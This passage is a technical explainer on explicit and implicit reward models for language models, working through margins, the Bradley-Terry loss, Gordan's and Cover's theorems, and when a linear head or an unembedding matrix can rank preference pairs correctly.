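# Linear reward heads and separable preferences: what explicit and implicit reward models can represent, and when they generalise

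## What are explicit and implicit reward models, and what is a reward margin?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use the reward to train other language models by reinforcement learning, filter training data and choose among candidate answers. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness, so developers fit the reward model to examples of human preference, usually starting from an existing language model. One common kind, the explicit reward model, has a small extra component that outputs the reward. The other, the implicit reward model, calculates the reward from the probabilities that the language model already assigns to the response, so it needs no extra component.

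### The parts of a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, split a language model into two parts. One is a neural network, today usually a transformer, which turns any token sequence v into a hidden representation h(v), a vector of D numbers. The other is the unembedding matrix U, which has one row of length D for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with h(v) is that token's logit, a raw score for the token as the next one in the sequence. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, which gives the probability of each possible next token w:

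π(w | v) = exp⟨U_w, h(v)⟩ / Σ_w′ exp⟨U_w′, h(v)⟩

A response y usually has many tokens. Its probability given the prompt x, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on v, the prompt plus the response tokens before it.

### Preference data, the loss and accuracy

Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes a typical dataset. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the label on roughly one pair in four depended on who labelled it.

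The reward margin of a pair is the difference between its two rewards,

m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The standard way to connect margins with human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the sigmoid function. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

−ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

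A margin of −1 gives a loss of 1.31, a margin of 0 gives ln 2 (about 0.69), a margin of 1 gives 0.31, and a margin of 3 gives 0.05. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. If a response to one prompt gets a reward of 3 and a response to another prompt gets 1, that doesn't show that the first response is better. The InstructGPT developers fixed the free constant by convention, adding a bias so that human-written demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

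Accuracy is a cruder measure than the loss. Each pair scores 1 if its margin is positive, 0.5 if the two rewards tie, and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average score. A reward model that gave every response the same reward would get 0.5. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on the preferences of the labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% on those of labellers held out from training.

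One set of margins can have a lower average loss than another but also lower accuracy. With two pairs, margins of −0.1 and 5 give an average loss of 0.38 and an accuracy of one half, while margins of 0.3 and 0.3 give a higher average loss, 0.55, and perfect accuracy. A small enough average loss does guarantee perfect accuracy. A pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least ln 2, so if the average loss over n pairs is below (ln 2)/n, every margin is positive. Razin and colleagues use this step to get from a vanishing training loss to perfect training accuracy.

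### Two rewards from one language model

An explicit reward model computes

r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩,

where h(x, y) is the hidden representation of the prompt and response together and u, the linear head, is a vector of D trained numbers. The InstructGPT developers built theirs by removing the final unembedding layer and training what was left to output a single number. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the same construction, with a projection to one number in place of the unembedding layers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is the most common design: run the network over prompt and response, take the hidden representation at the last real token, and apply the head there.

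The token position at which the reward is read matters because the head's output can change a lot within a response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) shows the output at every token of one response. It starts at −4.87, stays negative for most of the text and ends at 0.65 on the end-of-text token. Only that last value is the reward. In the same implementation, the head starts from random weights and the network under it starts from a fine-tuned language model.

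Many implementations also add a constant bias to the score, which cancels in every margin. What remains is

m = ⟨u, h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩.

The vector in the second slot is the difference vector of the pair. If the hidden representations stay fixed, it is the only thing about the pair that affects the margin. Not every production model has a single u. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, covers ArmoRM, whose head scores 19 separate objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt.

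The implicit reward takes a little more work to derive. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual objective for training a language model by reinforcement learning: make the expected reward high, minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model π_ref. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, times a positive constant β. The distribution that maximises this objective has a known form,

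π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the margin, and one can drop it. The implicit reward is the rest:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

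This formula defines a reward for any language model paired with a reference model. Training normally starts from the reference model, so the two probabilities are equal at first. Every reward is then zero, every pair is a tie, and accuracy is 0.5.

The implicit reward depends on how much training changes a response's probability, regardless of how probable the response is. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the preferred response's probability from one in a million to two in a million and halves the dispreferred response's from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. The rewards are then about 0.07 and −0.07. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correct, although the model would still produce the dispreferred response 250 times as often as the preferred one.

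Explicit and implicit reward models can share the starting language model, the preference data and the loss, and differ only in the formula for the reward. Even so, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) and several later papers report that they generalise differently. The two formulas use different parts of the network's output. The explicit reward depends on one hidden representation, at the end of the response. The implicit reward depends on the hidden representation before each token of the response and on that token's row of U.

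### What "a linear head over unembeddings" can mean

The phrase is ambiguous, and the three things it might describe have different trained parameters.

(a) It can mean a head u that is a vector in R^D, like the rows of U, and acts on hidden representations. This is the explicit reward model. Nadaf describes it as replacing the whole unembedding matrix with a single vector. One can picture u as the row of an extra token that never occurs in any text, with the reward as that token's logit.

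(b) It can mean the unembedding matrix U, as the linear parameter that training adjusts when the implicit reward model's network is held fixed. U is much larger than u. In Skywork-Reward, an eight-billion-parameter model that Nadaf also examined, D is 4,096, so u has 4,096 entries. At that width, U would have about 205 million entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

(c) It can mean a head assembled from rows of U. Append a question to the response, such as whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. With v standing for the whole text up to that point, the softmax denominators cancel and

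ln π(Yes | v) − ln π(No | v) = ⟨U_Yes − U_No, h(v)⟩.

The score is linear in the hidden representation, and its head is one row of the unembedding matrix minus another. *TOPReward* (2026), a robotics paper, includes a score of this form for judging whether a robot has completed its task, without fitting a reward model. The verifiers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) are an earlier variant that uses a single row. They scale and shift the logit of a reserved special token to predict whether a solution is correct. Razin and colleagues discuss a similar reward in an appendix, the probability of "Yes", which is not quite linear because the softmax denominator also depends on every other row of the matrix.

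A head built from fixed rows, such as "Yes" minus "No", is one particular choice of the vector u. If it ranks a set of pairs correctly, some trained head on the same representations can too, but the fixed head often fails on pairs that a trained head can rank correctly. The more interesting comparison, and the main one in Razin and colleagues' theory, is therefore between training the vector u and training the matrix U.

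### Three demands on the margin

"Gets the preferences right" also has several meanings. The weakest is that every margin is positive, which is the same as an accuracy of 1.

A stricter requirement than positive margins is that every margin be at least some threshold δ > 0. Razin and colleagues use this requirement to define a verifier, a reward model that gives every correct response to a task a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one. If a linear head gives every pair in a finite set a positive margin, scaling up u is enough to meet any threshold. For example, if the smallest margin is 0.05, multiplying u by 20 raises it to 1. The threshold matters only when the length of u is limited, or when the requirement covers infinitely many pairs, whose margins can all be positive and still come arbitrarily close to zero.

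The strictest requirement is that margins take exact values. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin is the log odds that a person prefers y⁺, so if 73 people in 100 prefer it, the margin should be ln(73/27), or about 0.99. These equations are much harder to satisfy than the inequalities needed for ranking. Let D be 1 and let two pairs have difference vectors 1 and 2. Any positive u ranks both pairs correctly, but the second margin is always twice the first, so no u can make both 0.99. Rescaling u still preserves the rankings, but it now spoils an exact fit. Ordinary preference data don't supply the target margins, because one label on a pair records only which response won. Estimating the log odds takes either many labels on the same pair or a model that pools information across pairs.

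### Representing the training pairs, and everything else

Most of the theory concerns positive margins. It also relies on the fixed-representation assumption, a simplification in which training changes only u or U and not the hidden representations. Without it, training could also change the representations, and the answer would depend on the details of the whole network. Razin and colleagues use the assumption in their proofs but not in their experiments.

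We can then ask whether any setting of the trained parameters makes every margin on the training pairs positive. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function has an equivalent of the form β ln(π/π_ref) for some language model π. They allow π to be any probability distribution over responses, but a particular network with fixed representations and a matrix of D columns can produce only some of these distributions, so their result does not settle the question for implicit reward models.

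A perfect fit to the training pairs may, by itself, imply very little about other pairs. Suppose D is 2 and the only training pair has the difference vector (1, 0). The heads (1, 5) and (1, −5) both give it a margin of 1. On a new pair with difference vector (0, 1), the first head gives a margin of 5 and the second gives −5.

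## When can a linear head on hidden representations rank every training pair correctly?

With the hidden representations fixed, an explicit reward model has only the D entries of u left to train. Razin and colleagues motivate this simplification with earlier reward models that performed competitively although the network under the head stayed fixed. Write d₁, …, dₙ for the difference vectors of the n training pairs. The head u ranks every pair correctly if

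⟨u, dᵢ⟩ > 0 for every i from 1 to n.

This is a system of n linear inequalities in D unknowns. The vectors with a positive inner product with u are those on one side of the hyperplane (a line in two dimensions) that passes through the origin and is perpendicular to u. So some head ranks every pair correctly exactly when all the difference vectors lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin.

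### Gordan's theorem

If someone tries many heads and all of them fail, a better one might still exist. A theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873 gives a way to rule that out. Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, a set of lecture notes, states it as a choice between two cases, exactly one of which holds:

- some u has a positive inner product with every dᵢ, or
- some weights p₁, …, pₙ, none of them negative and not all zero, make p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ = 0.

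The two cases can't both hold. If they did, the inner product of u with the weighted sum would be zero, because the sum is zero, and also positive, because the inner product is a weighted sum of positive margins.

To see why one of them must hold, we rescale the weights to sum to one. The possible weighted sums fill the convex hull of the difference vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If the hull does not contain the origin, let u be its nearest point to the origin. A short step from u towards any dᵢ stays inside the hull, so it can't end closer to the origin. Therefore ⟨u, dᵢ⟩ is at least ‖u‖², which is positive, so the head u gives every pair a positive margin.

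Anyone can confirm that the weights rule out a working head by checking that the weighted difference vectors sum to zero. A linear-programming solver can find either the weights or a working head. Border distinguishes two cases in which such weights exist. In the first, a difference vector is itself zero because the two responses have the same hidden representation, so they always tie. In the second, several non-zero difference vectors cancel when weighted. By Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result on convex hulls, at most D + 1 of them are needed. A conflict in two dimensions therefore needs at most three pairs, but with D = 2,048 it can take 2,049, too many for anyone to notice the conflict by reading through the data.

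### A response between two others

Suppose a prompt has three responses a, b and c, and the hidden representation of b lies exactly midway between those of a and c. Labellers prefer b to both of the others. Perhaps a is too short, c is too long and b is about right. The two difference vectors are

h_b − h_a = (h_c − h_a)/2 and h_b − h_c = (h_a − h_c)/2.

The two difference vectors add up to zero, so Gordan's theorem applies with both weights equal to 1, and no head can rank b above both a and c. This also follows directly, because for any u the reward of b is the average of the rewards of a and c, and an average can't exceed both of the numbers averaged.

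The ranking b, a, c is consistent, and a table with one reward per response would reproduce it. Contradictory or cyclic labels also give a zero combination, but they do so for any representations. A response whose representation lies anywhere in the convex hull of the others, not just at an exact midpoint, gets a weighted average of their rewards, so its reward can never be strictly the highest or the lowest.

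A linear head could put b first if each vector had one extra coordinate, equal to half its squared length. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) shows that ordering points by their distance from a chosen point amounts to a linear ordering once this coordinate is added. The head could then reward closeness to h_b. Training the whole network is another solution, since it can move h_b off the line between h_a and h_c.

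### One head for every prompt

When the hidden dimension D is in the thousands, a single prompt rarely has enough responses to prevent a linear head from ranking them correctly. It is harder to rank every training pair correctly because the same head u must work for all prompts. Suppose the pair for one prompt has the difference vector (1, 0) and the pair for another has (−1, 0). The head (1, 0) ranks the first pair correctly and the head (−1, 0) ranks the second correctly, but no head ranks both correctly.

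Three preferences can also conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose the first coordinate measures how detailed a response is and the second how warm it is. For one prompt, labellers prefer the more detailed response, with difference vector (1, 0). For another, they prefer the warmer one, (0, 1). For a third, say a request for a bare number, they prefer the response that is both less detailed and less warm, (−1, −1). A single linear head can rank any two of these pairs correctly, but not all three, because the three difference vectors add up to zero.

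Whether this happens in practice depends on how the network combines the prompt with the response. In the worst case, the hidden representation would be the sum of a vector determined by the prompt and one determined by the response. The prompt's vector would then cancel in every difference vector, so a head that ranked "Yes, that is safe" above "No, that is dangerous" for one question would do so for every question. A single head can work for many prompts only because h(x, y) encodes something about how well the response suits the prompt. In the example above, a coordinate for "as detailed as the user asked for" would let one head reward detail for the first prompt and brevity for the third.

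ArmoRM relaxes the constraint by weighting its 19 objective scores differently for each prompt. With the prompt fixed, the reward is still linear in the representation, but the effective head varies across prompts and is always a combination of the same 19 vectors.

### Raw and normalised margins

If b moves slightly off the line, so that h_a = (−1, 0), h_c = (1, 0) and h_b = (0, 0.1), the difference vectors become (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). The head (0, 1) then gives both pairs a margin of 0.1, while (0, 10) gives margins of 1 and (0, 100) gives margins of 10. The average training loss falls from 0.64 with the first head to about 0.00005 with the last, although all three heads rank every possible pair identically.

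Border uses the same rescaling in proving Gordan's theorem. The rescaling leaves the normalised margin (the smallest margin divided by the length of u) unchanged at 0.1 for all three heads.

Finding the head with the largest normalised margin is the same problem as finding the shortest head whose margins are all at least 1. Mohri's *Foundations of Machine Learning* shows, for linear classifiers, that the largest normalised margin is 1 divided by the length of that shortest head. In the example, the shortest head is (0, 10), which has length 10, so the largest normalised margin is 0.1. The shortest head is called the max-margin separator, and gradient descent on the standard loss approaches its direction. The largest normalised margin also equals the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the difference vectors, which appears in the proof of Gordan's theorem above. This distance is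 zero when no head ranks every pair correctly, and small when the data come close to a conflict.

The normalised margin measures how far a difference vector can shift before the ranking of its pair can flip. In the example, a shift of less than 0.1, whether from a change of wording or from rounding in the computation, can't flip the sign of the margin, but a larger shift in the wrong direction can. Moving b off the line makes a head possible, but if the move is tiny, small errors can still reverse the ranking.

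Margins divided by ‖u‖ still depend on the scale of the hidden representations, since doubling every representation doubles the normalised margin. Comparisons between different networks therefore need a further correction. Razin and colleagues divide each reward model's margins by the standard deviation of its rewards instead of by ‖u‖, which also works for implicit reward models.

### Preferred above zero, dispreferred below

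A positive margin leaves the level of the scores free. One could demand more, namely that every preferred response score above zero and every dispreferred one below it. Each pair then imposes two inequalities,

⟨u, h(x, y⁺)⟩ > 0 and ⟨u, h(x, y⁻)⟩ < 0.

A head that scores every preferred response above zero and every dispreferred response below zero also ranks every pair correctly, because every margin is positive. But a head can rank every pair correctly without meeting this condition. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred responses score 5 and 4 for one prompt, and −4 and −5 for another. Both margins are 1, but the first prompt's dispreferred response scores above zero and the second prompt's preferred response scores below it. Moving the cut-off away from zero doesn't help, because it would have to lie between 4 and 5 for the first prompt and between −5 and −4 for the second. If D is 1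 and these scores are also the hidden representations, no other head meets the condition either, because the preferred response at 5 scores above zero only if u is positive, and the one at −4 only if u is negative.

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, train for both versions. Their method, Direct Preference Heads, adds a reward head to a language model that keeps its unembedding matrix, so one model both writes candidate responses and picks the best of them. Their contrastive loss depends only on the margin. Their separable loss, without label smoothing, is

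−ln σ(r⁺) − ln σ(−r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and dispreferred responses. For the scores 5 and 4 it comes to about 4.02, and the same for −4 and −5. A head that gives every response a score of zero has a loss of only 1.39 per pair. The separable loss thus favours a head that can't rank anything over one that ranks both pairs correctly.

Label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with some small probability ε, also removes the incentive to scale u up without limit. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović prove that the separable loss is lowest when preferred responses score ln((1 − ε)/ε) and dispreferred ones score the negative of that. They use ε = 0.1, which gives targets of about 2.2 and −2.2. With the same ε, the contrastive loss is lowest when the margin between the two scores is about 2.2.

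Choosing among candidate answers to one prompt only requires ranking them correctly, but the separable loss still performed best overall in the paper's experiments, when paired with one particular head design. The data may have suited this loss, because many pairs set a correct answer to a test question against an incorrect one. A common dividing line between good and bad answers is reasonable there, but less so for ordinary chat data, where the preferred response to a hard prompt may still be poor. The best-performing head also wasn't strictly linear in h. It first passed h through a small trained non-linear network, which could itself move a response like b off the line between a and c.

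### How many orderings a head can produce

In a 1967 paper, Cover imagines an art judge who scores each of n paintings on D numerical attributes and ranks them by a weighted combination of the scores. He asks how many rankings the judge can produce by changing the weights. If the paintings are responses to one prompt and the weights are u, the answer is the number of ways a linear head can order the responses.

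Four points in a plane have 24 possible orderings, and a linear head can produce 12 of them. As u turns through a full circle, two points swap places whenever u is perpendicular to the line joining them. Four points form six pairs, and each pair swaps twice per turn, so the swaps divide the circle into 12 arcs with one ordering each. Cover's condition that no three points lie on a line is not quite enough to guarantee this count. The corners of a square meet the condition, but opposite sides are parallel, so some swaps happen simultaneously and only eight orderings remain.

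Which 12 orderings are available depends on how the four points are arranged. If no point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, each point can come first under some head. If one point does lie inside the triangle, it can never come first or last, so it must come second or third. In either position, the other three points can be ordered in six ways, which gives 12 orderings.

Writing Q(n, D) for the number of orderings of n points in D dimensions, Cover derives the recurrence

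Q(n+1, D) = Q(n, D) + n · Q(n, D−1).

In one dimension the count is always 2, one ordering for each sign of u. In a plane it is n(n−1), so a linear head can produce only 90 of the more than 3.6 million orderings of ten responses. Once D reaches n − 1, all n! orderings are available. InstructGPT's labellers sometimes ranked nine responses to a prompt, and eight dimensions are enough to produce any ordering of nine. At the widths of real language models, a linear head can therefore rank the responses to a single prompt in any order, unless their representations are specially aligned, as in the midpoint example.

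### How many pairs a head can fit

A labelling chooses which response in each pair is preferred, so n pairs have 2ⁿ labellings. Reversing a pair's label reverses the sign of its difference vector, so each labelling corresponds to a pattern of plus and minus signs. When the pairs come from many prompts, the relevant count is the number of these patterns that at least one linear head can fit.

The answer goes by the name of Cover's function counting theorem, after a paper of 1965. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the underlying result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. It assumes that the difference vectors are in general position, which here means that any D or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that some head fits is then

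C(n, D) = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{D−1} (n−1 choose k).

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one pair at a time. Each labelling of the first n pairs that some head fits extends to either one or two labellings when a new pair is added. If one of the fitting heads is exactly perpendicular to the new difference vector, tilting that head slightly one way or the other gives the new pair either label without changing the old ones, so the labelling extends to two. Otherwise all the fitting heads give the new pair the same label, and the labelling extends to only one. Heads perpendicular to the new vector have D − 1 free dimensions, so C(n, D−1) of the old labellings extend both ways. Hence C(n+1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

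If n is at most D, the sum covers every term and C(n, D) = 2ⁿ, so every labelling works. At n = D + 1, exactly two labellings fail: the one that produces a zero combination and its complete reversal. At n = 2D, exactly half of all labellings work. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) shows that the fraction of labellings that work drops more sharply around this point as D grows, and concludes that a linear rule has a natural capacity of two patterns per trained weight.

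The table applies the formula to D = 2,048, a common width for language models of about a billion parameters.

| Training pairs | Share of labellings that some head fits |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | all |
| 3,900 | 99.9% |
| 4,096 | 50% |
| 4,300 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | less than 10^(−14,000) |

With 2,000 pairs, some linear head would rank every pair as labelled even if the preferred responses had been chosen by coin toss. Perfect training accuracy here is therefore no evidence that the representations encode quality or anything else about human preferences. It also doesn't determine the ranking of a new pair. Because 2,001 is still below 2,048, one perfectly fitting head ranks the new pair one way and another ranks it the other way.

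UltraFeedback, the chat dataset on which Razin and colleagues trained, has tens of thousands of prompts. With 60,000 pairs, a linear head essentially never fits random labels, so a perfect fit to the real labels would be strong evidence that they follow some direction in the representation space. The number of pairs doesn't make such a fit unlikely, though, because people's preferences aren't random. If labellers always preferred the response with the larger first coordinate, the head (1, 0, …, 0) would rank every pair correctly, however many there were.

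The count also assumes general position, which ranked data violate. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply all the rest, and the 36 difference vectors span at most eight dimensions. The ranking therefore counts as closer to eight pairs than to 36. Representations may also vary mostly along a few directions. If all the difference vectors lie exactly in a subspace of 200 dimensions, and are otherwise in general position there, 200 replaces D and half of the labellings already fail at 400 pairs. If the vectors lie close to such a subspace but not exactly in it, the full count still holds, but many of the heads it counts must rely on tiny differences outside the subspace, so their normalised margins are also tiny. Cover's formula counts a fit with a normalised margin of 10⁻⁹ the same as any other. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino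 and Gherardi (2020) acknowledge in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* that extending the count to data with more realistic structure has been difficult.

### The "Yes" row minus the "No" row

A generative verifier is a language model that scores a response by answering a question about it. If the reward is the log-odds of "Yes" over "No", the verifier has the linear head U_Yes − U_No. Every condition above then applies, with h(v⁺) − h(v⁻) as the difference vector, so the verifier can't rank a response above both of two others if the response's representation lies midway between theirs.

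When the network and the unembedding matrix are fixed, u = U_Yes − U_No is fixed too, so this head ranks all n pairs correctly under only one of the 2ⁿ possible labellings. With ten randomly labelled pairs, its chance of ranking them all correctly is 1 in 1,024. It may do far better on real labels, because the language model has learned from ordinary text when "Yes" is the likely answer to a question. A developer can also reword the question, which the network reads before it computes h(v). This changes the representations and may align the difference vectors with the fixed head. If the developer instead trains the "Yes" and "No" rows of the unembedding matrix, U_Yes − U_No can become any vector in R^D, and the verifier can correctly rank exactly the same sets of pairs as an explicit reward model on h(v).

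Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also hold when the reward is the probability of "Yes". But that probability can rank responses differently from the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" when other tokens have nonzero probability. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 40% and "No" 10% after one response, and "Yes" 50% and "No" 40% after another. The second response has a higher probability of "Yes" but lower log-odds (0.22 against 1.39).

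The probability of "Yes" can rank a midpoint above both of its endpoints, which no linear head can do. Let D be 1, put a, b and c at −1, 0 and 1, and let the vocabulary consist of "Yes", with the row 0, and two other tokens with the rows 5 and −5. At b all three logits are zero, so "Yes" has a probability of one third. At a and c, one of the other tokens has nearly all the probability and "Yes" falls to about 0.7%, so b ranks first. The reverse ranking, with b below both a and c, is impossible whatever the rows are. The logarithm of the probability of "Yes" is a linear function of h minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is a convex function of h. It is therefore concave, so its value at a midpoint is never lower than the average of its values at the two ends.

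## When can the unembedding matrix rank the same pairs through token probabilities?

An implicit reward model has no head u, so if the hidden representations stay fixed, training can change only the unembedding matrix U. The reward depends on U through a softmax at every token of the response. Razin and colleagues simplify this in their proof by assuming that every training response is a single token. The softmax normaliser then cancels in the margin, and the problem is again linear separation.

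### From token probabilities to a linear margin

Let h_x be the hidden representation at the end of the prompt, before any response. The log-probability of a one-token response y is

ln π(y | x) = ⟨U_y, h_x⟩ − ln Σ_v exp⟨U_v, h_x⟩.

The sum over the vocabulary depends on the prompt but not on y, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt:

ln π(y⁺ | x) − ln π(y⁻ | x) = ⟨U_y⁺ − U_y⁻, h_x⟩.

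The reference model has the same network and the starting matrix U(0), so its log-probabilities differ by ⟨U_y⁺(0) − U_y⁻(0), h_x⟩. Subtracting this and multiplying by β gives the margin:

m = β⟨(U_y⁺ − U_y⁻) − (U_y⁺(0) − U_y⁻(0)), h_x⟩.

Write W = U − U(0) for the change that training makes. Then

m = β⟨W_y⁺ − W_y⁻, h_x⟩.

U can take any value, so W can too, and the starting matrix doesn't affect which sets of pairs the model can rank correctly.

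The margin is linear in W. It is the inner product of W with the input matrix β(e_y⁺ − e_y⁻)h_xᵀ, where e_y is the vector with a 1 in the position of token y and zeros elsewhere. This inner product multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the products. In the input matrix, the row for the preferred token is βh_x, the row for the dispreferred token is −βh_x, and every other row is zero. For example, with a vocabulary of a, b and c, β = 1, h_x = (2, 1) and b preferred to a, the rows for a, b and c are (−2, −1), (2, 1) and (0, 0).

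So the implicit model is a linear head with |V|·D weights instead of D, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. It represents a response as a vector with one block of D entries per token, with h_x in the block for the response's token. Linear classifiers can rank labels in the same way, which *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) calls Kesler's construction and credits to Nilsson (1965). Many of these weights may be redundant, because the rows for tokens that never occur in a training response don't affect any training margin, and adding the same vector to every row doesn't change any margin.

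### One prompt: any preferences without a cycle

Razin and colleagues assume that some U ranks every training pair correctly and deduce that the inputs are linearly separable. They don't examine which preferences allow such a U, but this also follows from Gordan's theorem. No such U exists if and only if some non-negative weights on the pairs, not all zero, make the weighted inputs sum to zero. Row by row, this means that for every token, the weighted sum of h_x over the pairs where it is preferred equals the weighted sum of h_x over the pairs where it is rejected.

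If all the pairs belong to one prompt and h_x is not zero, a conflict exists exactly when the pairs can be weighted so that every token's wins and losses have the same total weight. The loser of any pair with positive weight must then win another such pair, the loser of that pair must win another, and so on. Because the vocabulary is finite, the chain eventually returns to an earlier token, which makes a cycle such as a over b, b over c and c over a. Conversely, giving weight 1 to each pair in a cycle balances every token's wins and losses. The unembedding matrix can therefore represent a single prompt's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. Two labellers who disagree about a pair create a cycle of length two.

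When there is no cycle, one can write the matrix down. List the tokens in an order that agrees with all the preferences, give each token v a score s_v that rises towards the top of the list, and set

W_v = s_v · h_x / ‖h_x‖².

The inner product of W_v with h_x is then s_v, so every margin is β times a difference in scores. This works for any scores, so the matrix can also match exact log odds at one prompt, provided those log odds come from one score per token. If h_x is zero, every pair ties.

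Long rankings have small normalised margins, however. The shortest W that ranks k tokens in a fixed order spaces their scores equally, which gives a normalised margin of

β‖h_x‖ / √(k(k² − 1)/12).

That is 1.41 times β‖h_x‖ for two tokens, 0.11 times for ten, and about 0.0000003 times for a complete ranking of 50,000.

### Several prompts

If the prompts have linearly independent representations, the matrix can give each prompt its own ranking. For each prompt j, there is a vector g_j whose inner product is 1 with that prompt's representation and 0 with all the others. Setting W_v to the sum over prompts of (score of v at prompt j) · g_j gives every token the intended score at every prompt. With D = 2,048, the matrix can rank the whole vocabulary separately at each of up to 2,048 such prompts.

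With more than D prompts, some representation is always a linear combination of others, and conflicts become possible. Suppose h₃ = h₁ + h₂ and labellers prefer token a to token b at prompts 1 and 2. For any W,

⟨W_a − W_b, h₃⟩ = ⟨W_a − W_b, h₁⟩ + ⟨W_a − W_b, h₂⟩.

Both terms on the right must be positive, so a also beats b at prompt 3. If labellers prefer b there, no unembedding matrix ranks all three pairs correctly, even though the preferences at each prompt contain no cycle.

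How soon such conflicts appear depends on how often the pairs compare the same tokens. If every response is "Yes" or "No", the ranking depends on W only through the vector W_Yes − W_No, so the implicit model is a linear classifier that predicts which answer should rank higher for each prompt. It has D useful weights, the same as an explicit head, so Cover's count of labellings applies with prompt representations in place of difference vectors.

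Suppose each prompt has a different preferred token, which should rank above all other tokens. The matrix can satisfy any number of these preferences, provided no two prompt representations point in the same direction and D is at least 2. One way is to set each preferred token's row to its prompt's representation, scaled to unit length, and all other rows to zero. A unit vector has its largest inner product with h_x when it points in the same direction as h_x, so each preferred token ranks first at its own prompt. The margins can be very small, though. With 50,000 prompts spaced evenly around a circle, the preferred token's score exceeds the next-highest score by about eight parts in a billion.

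Cycles that run across prompts usually don't prevent the matrix from ranking every pair correctly either. Suppose labellers prefer a to b at one prompt, b to c at another and c to a at a third. These preferences conflict only if the three prompt representations can be given positive weights so that, for each token, the weighted representation where it is preferred equals the one where it is rejected. This requires all three representations to point in the same direction. If they don't, some matrix ranks all three pairs correctly.

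### Neither kind of reward model can do everything the other can

The unembedding matrix has thousands of times as many weights as the reward head, but it sometimes fails to rank pairs that the head ranks correctly. The following cases are constructed examples, not measurements.

In the earlier midpoint example, no linear head can rank b above both a and c. If a, b and c are single tokens, the implicit model can, because the preferences contain no cycle. Setting W_b = h_x and leaving the other rows at zero gives both pairs the margin β‖h_x‖². The positions of the three response representations are irrelevant because the implicit reward of a one-token response doesn't depend on them.

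For the opposite case, suppose two prompts have final vectors h₁ and h₂ = 2h₁, and the better answer is "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. Any W that ranks "Yes" first at prompt 1 also does so at prompt 2, with twice the margin, so no W ranks both pairs correctly. A linear head can, because it takes as input the representations that the network computes after the answer. If the difference vectors, preferred minus dispreferred, are (1, 0) for the first pair and (0, 1) for the second, the head (1, 1) ranks both correctly. A transformer can produce such differences even though h₁ and h₂ are parallel, because it processes the answer token using intermediate results from every position in the prompt, and those can differ between the two prompts.

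The implicit margin multiplies the prompt's vector h_x by a vector for the tokens, so the ranking of two tokens can change between prompts if h_x changes enough. An explicit head doesn't multiply separate prompt and response vectors, so the network has to combine the prompt and response in h(x, y).

However, the implicit model works only if h_x contains the information that determines which token is preferred. For yes-or-no questions, the frozen network must linearly separate questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no before it processes an answer. An explicit model can use information that is available only after the network has processed the question and proposed answer together.

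### The hidden representation as a head on the unembedding rows

So far U has varied while the hidden representations stayed fixed. With the roles reversed, a developer freezes U and trains the network, so that h_x moves from its starting value h_x(0). The margin becomes

m = β⟨U_y⁺ − U_y⁻, h_x − h_x(0)⟩.

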